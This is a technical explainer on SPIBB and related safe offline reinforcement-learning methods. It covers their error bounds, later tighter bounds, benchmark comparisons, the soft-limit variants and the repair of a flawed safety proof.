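At each decision, a wrong reward estimate can add an error of up to $\epsilon V_{\max}$, and a wrong estimate of where the option ends can add the same again. Discounting gives errors at later decisions less weight, and the weights sum to $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The factor 2 comes from the rewards, because an option may last many steps and collect a reward as large as a whole return. Laroche and colleagues suspect that this factor is unnecessary but have not proved it. Without it, the error term in the example would be 64, and the count needed for a shortfall of 0.1 would fall from 33 million to about 8 million.

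The last step applies this limit twice. The new policy may be worse in reality than in the estimated model, and the baseline may be better, each by at most $2\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The gap between them can therefore shrink by at most twice that amount:

$$\rho(\pi_{\text{SPIBB}},M^*)-\rho(\pi_b,M^*) \;\ge\; \rho(\pi_{\text{SPIBB}},\hat M)-\rho(\pi_b,\hat M)-\frac{4\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

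where $M^*$ is the real environment. Replacing $n$ with $N_\wedge$ in the formula for $\epsilon$ gives the theorem. The baseline qualifies for this comparison because it is an allowed policy, a fact that Petrik and colleagues also use in their own safety proof.

The inequality in the last step holds for every allowed policy, not just the baseline, so SPIBB's policy is also within the error term of the best allowed policy.

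Adding the two errors is cautious because it assumes that the estimated model overstates the new policy's performance and understates the baseline's, although the two policies may behave almost identically. In a small dataset with a threshold of 1,000, every state-action pair may be rare. SPIBB then returns the baseline itself, so the true shortfall is zero, but the formula still gives 18. Petrik and colleagues objected to the same excess caution in the standard safety test.

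### What 128 means

Returns in the toy world lie between 0 and 1, so the estimated gain cannot exceed 1 and $\zeta$ is at least 127. No policy can fall short of another by more than 1, so even a policy chosen at random would satisfy the guarantee.

The threshold must be about 328,000 observations per state-action pair for the error term to drop to 1. At that threshold, the guarantee still excludes no policy in Laroche and colleagues' experiment, because their baseline earns 0.4 and the worst possible policy earns 0. Reducing the error term to 0.4 requires about 2 million observations per pair.

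What the theorem does establish is how the risk depends on the data. For Basic RL, which trusts the estimated model everywhere, the corresponding result requires *every* state-action pair to have at least

$$\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

observations. For a shortfall of 0.1, this is about 8 million, a quarter of what SPIBB needs for each pair it changes. But a single action that the baseline never takes is enough to make the condition fail. Laroche and colleagues report that in all their experiments the largest error in this older result would have been 2, the maximum, so it would have said nothing about any of their datasets. SPIBB replaces the smallest count in the data with a number that the user chooses. A pair with no observations at all does not affect the error term, because SPIBB leaves the baseline's probability for it alone.

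The tradeoff is that SPIBB's guarantee has a weaker conclusion. If every pair has enough data, Basic RL comes close to the best of all policies, whereas SPIBB only comes close to the best of the policies it may choose from.

The theorem also supports raising the threshold as the dataset grows. If the threshold stays at 20, the formula gives 128 however large the dataset becomes. If the threshold rises with the square root of the dataset's size, the error term shrinks towards zero. Every pair the baseline regularly visits still passes the threshold eventually, because its count grows faster.

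Other methods with guarantees can do worse than SPIBB on long tasks. High-confidence policy improvement, a family of methods from the mid-2010s, estimates a new policy's return by reweighting recorded episodes by how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. It needs no model of the environment and works with infinitely many states. Laroche and colleagues point out that the data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task, while SPIBB's error term grows only linearly with the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ if $V_{\max}$ stays fixed. If $V_{\max}$ also grows with the horizon, the error term grows with the square of the horizon, and the count needed for a given shortfall grows with the fourth power.

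### Why users tune the threshold

A threshold of 33 million would make SPIBB pointless on most datasets. Laroche and colleagues used between 10,000 and 30,000 transitions in total in one of their tests, a simulated helicopter. Every state-action pair would count as rare at that threshold, and the method would return the baseline. They therefore treat $N_\wedge$ as a setting to adjust, and say it should be large enough for safety but small enough to leave room for improvement. Their thresholds for the helicopter, 5 and 10, are millions of times smaller than the theorem's figure for a shortfall of 0.1 in the toy world.

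Users pick $N_\wedge$ and $\delta$ and then compute the shortfall $\zeta$, rather than working out the threshold from a shortfall they would accept. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes choosing the threshold first as the usual practice in 2026, and calls the counts needed for a tight guarantee prohibitively large.

Tuning a threshold requires a way to check whether it is safe. Laroche and colleagues could do this because they used simulated environments, where they drew 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each and measured its true performance. A hospital has one dataset and cannot try out policies on patients to find the best threshold. It can take a value from simulations or choose one by judgement, but it cannot use the theorem to determine whether a threshold of 20 is enough for its own records. The formula only shows which changes call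 for more caution, such as a longer horizon.

### Tighter bounds

Much of the logarithm in the theorem comes from the factor $2^{|S|}$. It contributes 17.3 out of 25.6 in the 25-state example, and would contribute 69 out of 79 with 100 states. The factor is there because an action could lead to any state. Wienhöft and colleagues removed it without changing the algorithm.

Their idea is to replace one random event with many outcomes by a chain of events with two outcomes each. In the toy world, a move goes in the requested direction with probability 0.75, to either side with probability 0.10 each, and backwards with probability 0.05. The same move can take place in stages:

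1. Go in the requested direction with probability 0.75. Otherwise continue.
2. Go left with probability 0.4. Otherwise continue.
3. Go right with probability 2/3 and backwards with probability 1/3.

The overall probabilities are unchanged. Going backwards, for instance, has a probability of $0.25 \times 0.6 \times 1/3 = 0.05$. The intermediate stages become extra states with no rewards, no discounting and only one available action, so every policy keeps its value. Nobody has to build this larger process, because it exists only in the proof. It has at most $|S|^2|A|$ states, but each action now has two outcomes, so $2^{|S|}$ becomes $2^2$. The error term keeps its form, but the logarithm inside it changes to

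$$\log\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}.$$

The required count now grows logarithmically rather than linearly with the number of states. The new bound is at least as good as the old one whenever $2^{|S|} \ge 4|S||A|$, which for four actions means seven or more states.

A second improvement uses the fact that an event with two outcomes is like a coin toss. Weissman's inequality works for any number of outcomes, but for a coin one can calculate directly how uncertain its bias is after $n$ tosses. Wienhöft and colleagues start from the assumption that every bias is equally likely, which makes the uncertainty after the tosses a *beta distribution*. They then take the width of an interval that contains the true bias with the required probability. The interval is widest when the tosses split evenly, so they use that case for every pair:

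$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(1-2\,I^{-1}_{\delta_T/2}\Big(\tfrac{N_\wedge}{2}+1,\tfrac{N_\wedge}{2}+1\Big)\right), \qquad \delta_T=\frac{\delta}{|S|^2|A|^2}.$$

Here $I^{-1}_{p}(a,b)$ is the $p$-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. The formula cannot be solved for $N_\wedge$ directly, so a computer searches for the smallest count that works. Engelen and colleagues still called this the best-known bound in 2025.

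Wienhöft and colleagues compare the bounds for a problem with four actions, $V_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.95$, $\delta=0.1$ and a shortfall of at most 0.1. Their formulas give the following numbers of observations per pair.

| States | Original theorem | Two outcomes | Two outcomes with beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million | 12 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
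| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million | 22 million |
| 10,000 | 8.9 billion | 33 million | 27 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues put the reduction in required counts from the two-outcome bound at a factor of 10 for around 100 states, but the formulas give a factor of 4.8 there and reach 10 at about 250 states. The reduction is very large for large problems, but the required counts are still far too high to collect. Wienhöft and colleagues themselves call the requirement of more than 10 million observations per pair at 100 states infeasible in practice.

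The proof also seems to have a gap. It treats the single action in each extra state as rare, so that options run straight through the intermediate stages. An option can then end in any of the original next states, not just two, yet the proof applies the bound for two outcomes, and the paper does not explain why that bound still holds. Until someone fills the gap, the original theorem's larger figures are safer to quote.

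Wienhöft and colleagues also tested the effect of the tighter bounds in practice. They ran SPIBB with a conventional threshold, calculated $\zeta$ from the original theorem, and found the lower thresholds that give the same $\zeta$ under the new bounds. In the toy world, SPIBB with the beta threshold began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as with the conventional threshold.

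With 25 states, 4 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, a threshold of 100 under the original theorem gives the same guarantee as 56 under the two-outcome bound and 28 under the beta bound. The guarantee is empty in all three cases, because the error term $\zeta$ is about 57 and returns cannot exceed 1. The test is still evidence that a lower threshold allows earlier improvement, whichever bound is used to justify that threshold. Whether the lower threshold is safe has to be judged from the worst runs rather than from the matching values of $\zeta$.

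With a conventional threshold of 20, the two error terms cannot be matched. The original is 128, while the beta version cannot exceed 80 at any threshold, because the interval for a probability is never wider than 1. A search for an equally good threshold would return the lowest one available, making SPIBB practically the same as Basic RL.

### Getting more from each observation

With better inequalities, the guarantee still requires millions of observations per state-action pair. Another approach is to use knowledge about the environment, so that one observation counts towards several estimates.

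Engelen and colleagues pool counts in environments where different actions share the same probabilities. In Frozen Lake, a standard test problem, a player slips on the ice with the same probability everywhere, so a slip in one place is evidence about all the others. Their version of SPIBB adds up the counts of all state-action pairs known to follow the same pattern and compares the total with the threshold. The user has to know which pairs match but not the probabilities themselves. Engelen and colleagues argue that the safety proof still holds because pooling only merges repeated runs of the same experiment. If 100 pairs followed one pattern and had 1,000 observations each, the pooled count would be 100,000. A threshold of 100,000 has an error term of 1.8, compared with 18 at a threshold of 1,000, but the guarantee is still too weak to exclude anything in the toy world.

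Engelen and colleagues also remove some actions before looking at the data. Given which transitions are possible, they calculate the best and worst results each action could produce under any transition probabilities. If these limits prove that an optimal policy would never take an action, they need no data about it. A slower variant uses the exact formulas for the probabilities and can rule out more actions. In tests on five environments, the techniques increased data efficiency by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers say the guarantee stays the same.

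Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses a different kind of structure. In many problems, a state consists of several variables, each of which depends on only a few of the others. In one of his examples, a building has three rooms in a row, and the first room's next temperature depends on the first two rooms but not on the third. If each room has ten temperature levels, the building has 1,000 states. An ordinary table of counts would split the evidence about the first room among all 1,000, but only the 100 combinations of the first two rooms' temperatures matter. Counting by those combinations gives each estimate ten times as many records on average. In such problems, the amount of data needed grows polynomially with the number of parameters in the model, while the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables.

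Unlike ordinary SPIBB, this version can take actions that the baseline never took in a given state. If the baseline took the action in other states where the relevant variables had the same values, those records can supply the missing estimate. The method can therefore improve a baseline that always takes the same action in each state, which ordinary SPIBB cannot change. When the dependencies between variables are unknown, Simão's other algorithms learn them from the same dataset, and he proves a safety guarantee for those algorithms too.

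## Does the filter make learned policies safer in tests?

In simulated tests, SPIBB's worst policies usually perform about as well as the baseline, while planning directly in the estimated model sometimes produces very bad ones. SPIBB helps most when the baseline is already good. When the baseline is poor, simpler methods do better on small datasets. Most of the evidence comes from Laroche and colleagues, who tested SPIBB in 2019 on a gridworld and on randomly generated problems, giving the learner the baseline's exact probabilities in both.

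### The gridworld

The gridworld from the earlier examples is a 5×5 grid with 25 states and 4 actions. The learner starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the top right corner. A move goes in the requested direction 75% of the time and otherwise slips sideways or backwards. The best possible policy has a return of 0.6, which corresponds to reaching the goal in about 10 steps. The baseline's return of 0.4 corresponds to about 18 steps.

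Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times. In each run, the baseline produced datasets of between 10 and 10,000 trajectories, where a trajectory is one complete trip to the goal. Each method trained a policy on each dataset, and the researchers measured that policy's actual performance. The 1%-CVaR for a given dataset size is therefore the average performance of the 1,000 worst policies.

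Besides Basic RL, the experiments compared SPIBB with three methods designed to be cautious. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) trains a policy on part of the data and mixes it with the baseline in various proportions. It then uses the rest of the data to pick the mixture with the highest lower bound on its return. Robust MDPs plan for the worst plausible model. Reward-adjusted MDPs (RaMDP), from Petrik and colleagues, subtract a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions.

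| Method | Mean performance | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic RL | above the baseline, far from the optimum | very poor, at times even on large datasets |
| HCPI | cautious on small datasets, slightly better than Basic RL on large ones | close to the baseline |
| Robust MDPs | worse than Basic RL | too low to appear on the graph |
| RaMDP | joint best | very poor on small datasets |
| $\Pi_b$-SPIBB | slightly behind the best | slightly behind $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB |
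| $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB | joint best | above the baseline |

RaMDP and $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB performed equally well on average but differed in their worst runs.

The random slips help explain why Basic RL made errors on actions with only one or two trials, even with large datasets. The useful directions in this grid are up and right. If the data contain a single trial of "down" in some state in the middle of the grid, there is a 15% chance that the move slipped to the right (10%) or upwards (5%). In that case, "down" always leads towards the goal in the estimated model, so it gets a higher estimated value than "up", which has many trials and fails in some of them. A policy based on this estimate chooses "down" every time it reaches the state, and moves away from the goal 85% of the time. If ten states each have a single trial of "down", the chance that at least one of those trials slipped towards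 the goal is 80%.

Basic RL's average performance also did not rise steadily as the dataset grew. A likely reason is that small datasets contain no trials of the rarest actions, so Basic RL avoids them. As the dataset grows, more of these actions appear only once or twice, so misleading estimates become more common until further data corrects them. The irregularity disappeared when the data came from a random policy, which tries all actions equally often.

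Robust MDPs failed for the opposite reason. Their policies stayed in the middle of the grid and never went to the goal. The dataset contains the most moves in the middle, so it is nearly certain that staying there yields a reward of zero. Some states near the goal have few observations, and the set of plausible models allows for errors in rewards as well as in transitions. In the worst plausible model, going near the goal could therefore yield a negative return.

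HCPI was nearly safe, but it balanced safety and improvement best at a setting where the lower bound holds with only 10% confidence. Three ways of estimating the return gave similar results.

Robust MDPs and RaMDP normally include a safety test that returns the baseline whenever the new policy does not pass. No policy passed in these experiments, so with the test, both methods would have returned the baseline every time. Laroche and colleagues left the test out to compare the learned policies. Their results therefore overstate the danger of using either method with its test, although neither would have improved on the baseline.

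### Good and poor baselines

A single gridworld with a single baseline could happen to suit one method, so Laroche and colleagues also generated a new problem for every run. Each problem has four actions per state, and each action can lead to four next states. The only reward is a 1 for reaching the final state, which is the one hardest to reach from the start. The number of states is 50 in the main text and 25 in the appendix. The difference probably matters little, since the researchers report similar results from preliminary tests with other sizes.

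They controlled the quality of the baseline with a number $\eta$ between 0.1 and 0.9:

$$\rho(\pi_b) = \eta\,\rho(\pi^*) + (1-\eta)\,\rho(\tilde\pi),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\tilde\pi$ chooses actions at random. If the best policy earns 0.6 and the random one 0.2, a baseline with $\eta = 0.9$ earns 0.56 and one with $\eta = 0.1$ earns 0.24.

With a poor baseline ($\eta = 0.1$), Basic RL and RaMDP had the best averages and were also the safest. SPIBB, with a threshold of 10, was too cautious on small datasets but caught up on larger ones. This fits how the filter works, because a nearly random baseline tries every action fairly often, so the data contain few of the isolated trials that mislead Basic RL. Falling back on such a baseline loses a lot of performance.

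With a good baseline ($\eta = 0.9$), $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB had the best average performance, followed by RaMDP, $\Pi_b$-SPIBB and Basic RL, all fairly close together. In the worst 1% of runs, only the two SPIBB variants were safe by Laroche and colleagues' standard. A good baseline seldom takes bad actions, so the data contain little information about them, and changing the policy could do much more harm than good.

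The scale of these results needs some care. Because every run uses a different problem, Laroche and colleagues report a normalised score:

$$\frac{\rho(\pi)-\rho(\pi_b)}{\rho(\pi^*)-\rho(\pi_b)}.$$

A score of 0 means that the policy matches the baseline, and 1 means that it matches the optimum. The score divides the change in return by the gap between the two, so small losses look large when the baseline is good. With $\eta = 0.9$, a score of −0.5 means that the return drops from 0.56 to 0.54, while with $\eta = 0.1$ it would mean a drop from 0.24 to 0.06. Laroche and colleagues remark that −0.5 is still a good result in the hard case, which suggests that SPIBB's worst runs fell somewhat below the baseline. They add that the safety theorem predicts this loss, but the theorem only permits it, since at a threshold of 10 it permits any loss.

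A follow-up by Nadjahi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original paper, repeated the test with $\eta = 0.9$. Basic RL and RaMDP had the best averages, but they were again unsafe, while SPIBB was safe. Simão and colleagues summarise the follow-up as showing that RaMDP and the SPIBB family tied on average performance and that the SPIBB family was significantly more reliable. The ranking by average performance therefore depends on the details of the test, but the result for the worst runs was the same both times.

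### Sensitivity to the threshold

Laroche and colleagues ran the gridworld test with nine thresholds between 5 and 100. Higher thresholds made both variants more cautious, as expected. In the worst 1% of runs, the only losses were slight and occurred for $\Pi_b$-SPIBB with a low threshold and datasets of 10 trajectories. Such a dataset contains roughly 200 moves, or about two for each state-action pair. At a threshold of 20, both variants were safe and still came close to the optimum on large datasets.

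On the random problems with $\eta = 0.9$, $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB became slightly unsafe when the threshold was too low. Raising the threshold removed the losses and kept some improvement over the baseline, but a higher threshold takes more data to reach. If the baseline takes an action 5% of the time, the state must be visited about 100 times for that action to reach a threshold of 5, and about 2,000 times for it to reach a threshold of 100.

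In the gridworld, SPIBB worked over a twentyfold range of thresholds, while RaMDP worked only in a narrow range of penalty settings. At 0.003, RaMDP was one of the two best methods on average. At 0.002, the penalty had almost no effect and the results resembled Basic RL's. At 0.004, the learned policies avoided the goal, as robust MDP policies did.

The right penalty also depends on the size of the rewards, whereas a count means the same thing in any problem. Scholl and colleagues tuned both methods on random problems and on Wet Chicken, a simulation in which a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. The best penalty setting was 0.05 on the random problems and 40 times larger, at 2, on Wet Chicken, while the best thresholds were 10 and 7.

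RaMDP might also have done better on the random problems in the 2019 comparison with a setting chosen for them. Laroche and colleagues reported its results there with a setting of 0.003, which was the best value for the gridworld. Scholl and colleagues preferred a value about 17 times larger on similar problems with the same reward of 1.

### Later benchmarks

No later benchmark repeats the whole 2019 comparison. The two most recent ones leave out ordinary planning (Basic RL), so they can test whether SPIBB's worst policies stay near the baseline, but not whether SPIBB is still safer than Basic RL.

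| Benchmark | Problems | Runs | Runs in the worst 1% | Thresholds | Includes Basic RL? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues, 2019 | gridworld, random problems | 100,000 | 1,000 | 5 to 100 | yes |
| Scholl and colleagues, 2022 | random problems, Wet Chicken | 10,000 | 100 | 7 and 10 | yes |
| Engelen and colleagues, 2025 | four standard problems and a new one | 1,024 | about 10 | 200 and 1,000 | no |
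| *Robust Probabilistic Shielding*, 2026 | three standard problems and a new Pacman maze | 1,000 | 10 | 3 and 7 | no |

Scholl and colleagues, who work at two Munich universities and at Siemens, were not involved in developing SPIBB. They left out HCPI and robust MDPs because both had done badly in the earlier tests, so their benchmark provides no new evidence on either. The best-performing SPIBB variant used a gradual limit instead of the fixed threshold.

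The random problems that Scholl and colleagues used also correct a possible bias. Laroche and colleagues built each baseline by starting from the best policy and adding noise until its performance dropped to the target. The actions that such a baseline rarely takes are usually bad, which favours methods that fall back on the baseline, especially $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB. Scholl and colleagues turned one ordinary state into a second goal after building the baseline. The baseline was not designed to reach this goal, so the best route may depend on actions that it rarely takes.

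The 2025 benchmark by Engelen and colleagues is less favourable to SPIBB. Even at a threshold of 200, twice the highest value in the 2019 gridworld, some policies did worse than the baseline in three of the five problems: a taxi simulation, a resource-gathering task and a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. The losses were larger for the version of SPIBB that pools counts from matching state-action pairs, because one wrong estimate then affects many pairs. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold to 1,000 reduced the losses. A threshold that is safe in one problem can evidently be too low in another.

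Engelen and colleagues point out that every loss was within the shortfall $\zeta$ that the theory allows. That is little reassurance, because the allowed shortfall was about 2,895 in the taxi problem. In rock-paper-scissors it was 41 at a threshold of 200 and 19 at a threshold of 1,000. If each round is worth at most one point either way, two policies can differ by at most 40 points over 20 rounds. A limit of 41 would then rule out nothing, and a limit of 19 would still allow a loss of almost half the maximum difference.

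The 2026 benchmark tested SPIBB with weak baselines. In three of the four problems, the baseline chose its action at random half the time, and in Wet Chicken it did so 95% of the time. SPIBB also had to use an estimate of the baseline made from the data, which makes the test harder than the 2019 ones. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding* compares ordinary SPIBB with a version that adds a *shield*, a rule that forbids actions whose worst-case risk of ending in a known unsafe state is too high. Unlike SPIBB, the shield requires knowing in advance which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

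With small datasets, the shielded version did better on average and in the worst runs. In Frozen Lake, where the player has to avoid holes in the ice, neither version's policies reached the goal. Ordinary SPIBB's policies still took unsafe actions, while the shielded policies almost never had a negative return, which here means a risk of falling into a hole. The largest gap was in a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of runs with the shield scored higher than the average run without it at every dataset size. With little data, most state-action pairs are below the threshold, so SPIBB mostly copies the baseline, including its random moves towards the ghosts.

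## Is a hard threshold better than a soft limit or a penalty?

In tests, a soft limit has generally done better than a hard threshold, both on average and in the worst runs. Methods that penalise rarely tried actions often have an even higher average, but their worst policies are less reliable, especially with little data. The original safety proof for the soft limit turned out to be wrong, despite its good results.

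The main objection to a hard threshold is that it treats nearly equal counts very differently. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB copies the baseline's probability for an action with 19 observations but can freely change the probability for an action with 20. The typical error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the count, so the extra observation reduces the error by only about 2.5%. SPIBB also treats an action with 20 observations the same as one with 20,000, even though the typical error is about 32 times smaller for the second.

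### A budget for each state

Nadjahi and colleagues replaced the threshold with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, gives every state the same allowance $\epsilon$, and each change to the baseline's probabilities uses up some of it:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s)\big| \le \epsilon.$$

The *error function* $e(s,a)$ measures how uncertain the estimate for a state-action pair is, so changes to the probabilities of rare actions carry more weight. Moving probability from one action to another counts as a change to both.

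Suppose the error is 0.1 for common actions and 0.5 for rare ones, and the budget is 0.08. Moving a probability of 0.4 from one common action to another uses $0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.08$, which is the whole budget. Moving only 0.1 from a common action to a rare one uses $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.06$. The budget therefore allows either change but not both.

The four-action state from earlier, with the same errors, shows what increasing the budget allows. Its actions have estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the first and fourth are rare.

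| Budget $\epsilon$ | Best allowed probabilities | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 (baseline) | 2.6 |
| 0.08 | 0.1, 0, 0.7, 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.14 | 0, 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.34 | 0, 0, 0.3, 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.52 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.0 |

A budget of 0.08 gives the same policy as $\Pi_b$-SPIBB, and a budget of 0.14 gives the same policy as $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB. Between the listed budgets, the probabilities change gradually, without the sudden jumps that a threshold causes.

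$\Pi_b$-SPIBB is a special case of the soft limit, with an infinite error for rare pairs and an error of $\epsilon/2$ for all others. The infinite error prevents any change to the probabilities of rare actions. The absolute changes in a state's probabilities add up to at most 2, so the budget of $\epsilon$ allows any change among the well-observed actions.

In practice, the error comes from the count. One of the two formulas that Nadjahi and colleagues use is

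$$e_Q(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(s,a)}\log\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}}.$$

With 25 states, 4 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.91 after 20 observations and 0.09 after 2,000. The other formula, $e_P$, is the larger bound on transition errors from SPIBB's theorem.

Soft-SPIBB differs from SPIBB only in the improvement step. An exact version solves a small optimisation problem in each state. A faster, approximate version takes probability from the lowest-valued action and gives it to the action that offers the largest gain in value per unit of error, then moves on to the next-lowest action until the error budget runs out. This order can waste some of the budget. In the four-action state, the approximate version starts by moving probability from the first action to the third, which gains 3.3 per unit of budget, although moving it from the second to the third would gain 5.

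Using the approximate version of Soft-SPIBB loses little performance in practice. Nadjahi and colleagues found that the exact version did slightly better than the approximate one on average and slightly worse in the worst runs, but took much longer. The approximate version ran faster than $\Pi_b$-SPIBB and took about twice as long as Basic RL.

### The soft limit in tests

On Nadjahi and colleagues' random problems with a good baseline, the approximate soft limit with a budget of 2 beat both SPIBB variants with a threshold of 10, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Even in the worst 0.1%, it fell slightly below the baseline only with the strongest baseline and fewer than 20 trajectories.

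Nadjahi and colleagues designed the test to show this advantage. They added an easier second goal after building the baseline, as Scholl and colleagues later did, and a hard threshold can block the rarely taken actions that lead to it. But in Scholl and colleagues' tests, the soft versions also beat both SPIBB variants on Wet Chicken, which had no added goal, so the advantage does not depend entirely on the second goal.

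In a simulated helicopter task that required a neural network, the soft limit again did better than SPIBB on average and in the worst 10% of 300 runs. Its performance also depended less on the setting chosen, which matters to anyone who can't try several settings before deployment.

On the random problems, Scholl and colleagues got the best results from the soft limit with $\epsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 1$. When $\delta$ is 1, the error formula holds with probability at least zero, so it guarantees nothing and only sets the scale of the penalty for change. With $e_Q$, these settings allow a complete switch between two actions with at least 12 observations each. The best threshold for SPIBB on the same problems was 10, so the two methods allow complete switches at about the same number of observations. The soft limit is more permissive mainly because it also allows partial changes to actions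 with fewer observations.

### Where the safety proof fails

Nadjahi and colleagues claimed that Soft-SPIBB was provably safe, and Simão and colleagues later cited its guarantee. Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof relies on an assumption that is false in general. The assumption concerns how uncertainty changes from one step to the next:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e_P(\text{next pair})\big]}{e_P(s,a)} \;<\; \frac{1}{\gamma} \quad \text{for every pair } (s,a).$$

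The numerator is the average error of the next state-action pair when the baseline chooses the next action. The assumption allows it to exceed the current pair's error, but by less than a factor of $1/\gamma$. The proof needs this because errors in later values feed back into earlier ones. Discounting multiplies these errors by $\gamma$ at each step, so their sum stays bounded only if they grow by less than a factor of $1/\gamma$ per step.

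The counterexample is a state with a single action that leads to one of several end states with equal probability. Suppose there are two end states and the data contain 100 passes through the first state. About 50 passes reach each end state, so the error there is about $\sqrt{100/50} \approx 1.41$ times the error at the first state. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.05. More data doesn't help, because the passes would still split between the two end states, and an uneven split only raises their average error.

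With $k$ end states, the error grows by a factor of at least $\sqrt{k}$, so a counterexample exists for every discount factor between 0 and 1. Two end states are enough when $\gamma$ is above about 0.71. The same problem can occur wherever a well-observed action leads to many states that appear in the data only through that action. On the random problems, Scholl and colleagues found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption for every pair when the discount factor was above 0.6.

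The counterexample has only one action, so every policy is the same as the baseline and none can do worse. It therefore disproves the assumption without showing that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe. SPIBB's theorem doesn't use the assumption, so it is unaffected.

Nadjahi and colleagues also proved a theorem that avoids the assumption by requiring the new policy to be *advantageous*. In every state, its actions must be on average at least as good as the baseline's, when each action is valued as if the baseline took over afterwards. Soft-SPIBB's first round meets this requirement, but later rounds may not, because they use the new policy's values instead. In the tests, stopping after one round was no safer and did worse on large datasets.

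The proof of that theorem also had a gap. It applied Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of independent samples, to values from the estimated model, which are not such averages.

### A version with a valid proof

Scholl and colleagues repaired the theorem in two ways. They estimated the baseline's values by averaging the returns that actually followed each state-action pair in the data. They also added a constraint that keeps the policy advantageous in every round:

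$$\sum_a \hat Q_{\text{data}}(s,a)\,\pi(a|s) \;\ge\; \sum_a \hat Q_{\text{data}}(s,a)\,\pi_b(a|s).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting method, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, falls short of the baseline by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon\, G_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $G_{\max}$ is a limit on the size of any return.

The proof compares the two policies in each state the new policy visits, using the baseline's true values, and splits each comparison into an estimated part and an error. The new constraint ensures that the estimated part is never negative, and the budget limits the error to $\epsilon\, G_{\max}$. Summing the discounted errors gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The proof never uses the estimated transition probabilities, so the factor $2^{|S|}$ does not appear.

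This guarantee can rule out bad policies at settings that still allow some improvement. In Wet Chicken, the baseline scored 29.5 and the best policy 43.1. With $G_{\max} = 40$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the shortfall from the baseline is at most 8, so the new policy should score at least 21.5. SPIBB would need about 2 million observations per state-action pair for the same guarantee, so Scholl and colleagues left it out of the test.

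The table shows the average score in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs. The third column uses a different error formula, Maurer and Pontil's, which accounts for how much the returns vary.

| Recorded steps | Adv-Soft-SPIBB | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, variance-based error | DUIPI | DUIPI's predicted minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
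| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

DUIPI (Schneegass et al., 2010) lowers each action's value by a multiple of its estimated standard deviation. Its results on large datasets are much better, but its predicted minimum depends on several approximations, which include treating estimates as uncorrelated and values as normally distributed.

Adv-Soft-SPIBB gains almost nothing from 5,000 steps, even though the problem has only 25 states. Halving the budget raises the guaranteed minimum to 25.5 but lowers the variance-based version's result after a million steps from 35.4 to 33.2.

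The guarantee also requires the returns for each state-action pair to be independent. Returns recorded along one long trajectory overlap, so they don't strictly meet this condition. In the tests, no run fell below the guaranteed minimum, which Scholl and colleagues took as a sign that the bound may be too loose.

The version that performed best has no proof. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB charges the budget only when an action becomes more likely:

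$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\max\{0,\;\pi(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s)\} \le \epsilon.$$

It is the soft counterpart of $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB. In the four-action state, moving all the probability of the first two actions to the third now counts as 0.05 toward the limit instead of 0.14. Scholl and colleagues found that this version performed best of all the SPIBB methods on both benchmarks, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The original soft limit came next, slightly ahead of Adv-Soft-SPIBB. But the new version can still drop a rare action that is better than it looks, because reducing an action's probability doesn't count toward the limit.

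### Penalties instead of limits

Penalty methods lower the estimated value of uncertain actions and then let the policy choose freely. The simplest is RaMDP, the reward-adjusted method from the earlier tests. Its penalty depends on the count:

$$\tilde R(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) - \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}.$$

Petrik and colleagues derived the penalty as a workable approximation to their NP-hard comparison with the baseline, and Laroche and colleagues added the adjustable strength $\kappa$. The method no longer uses the baseline, only the counts.

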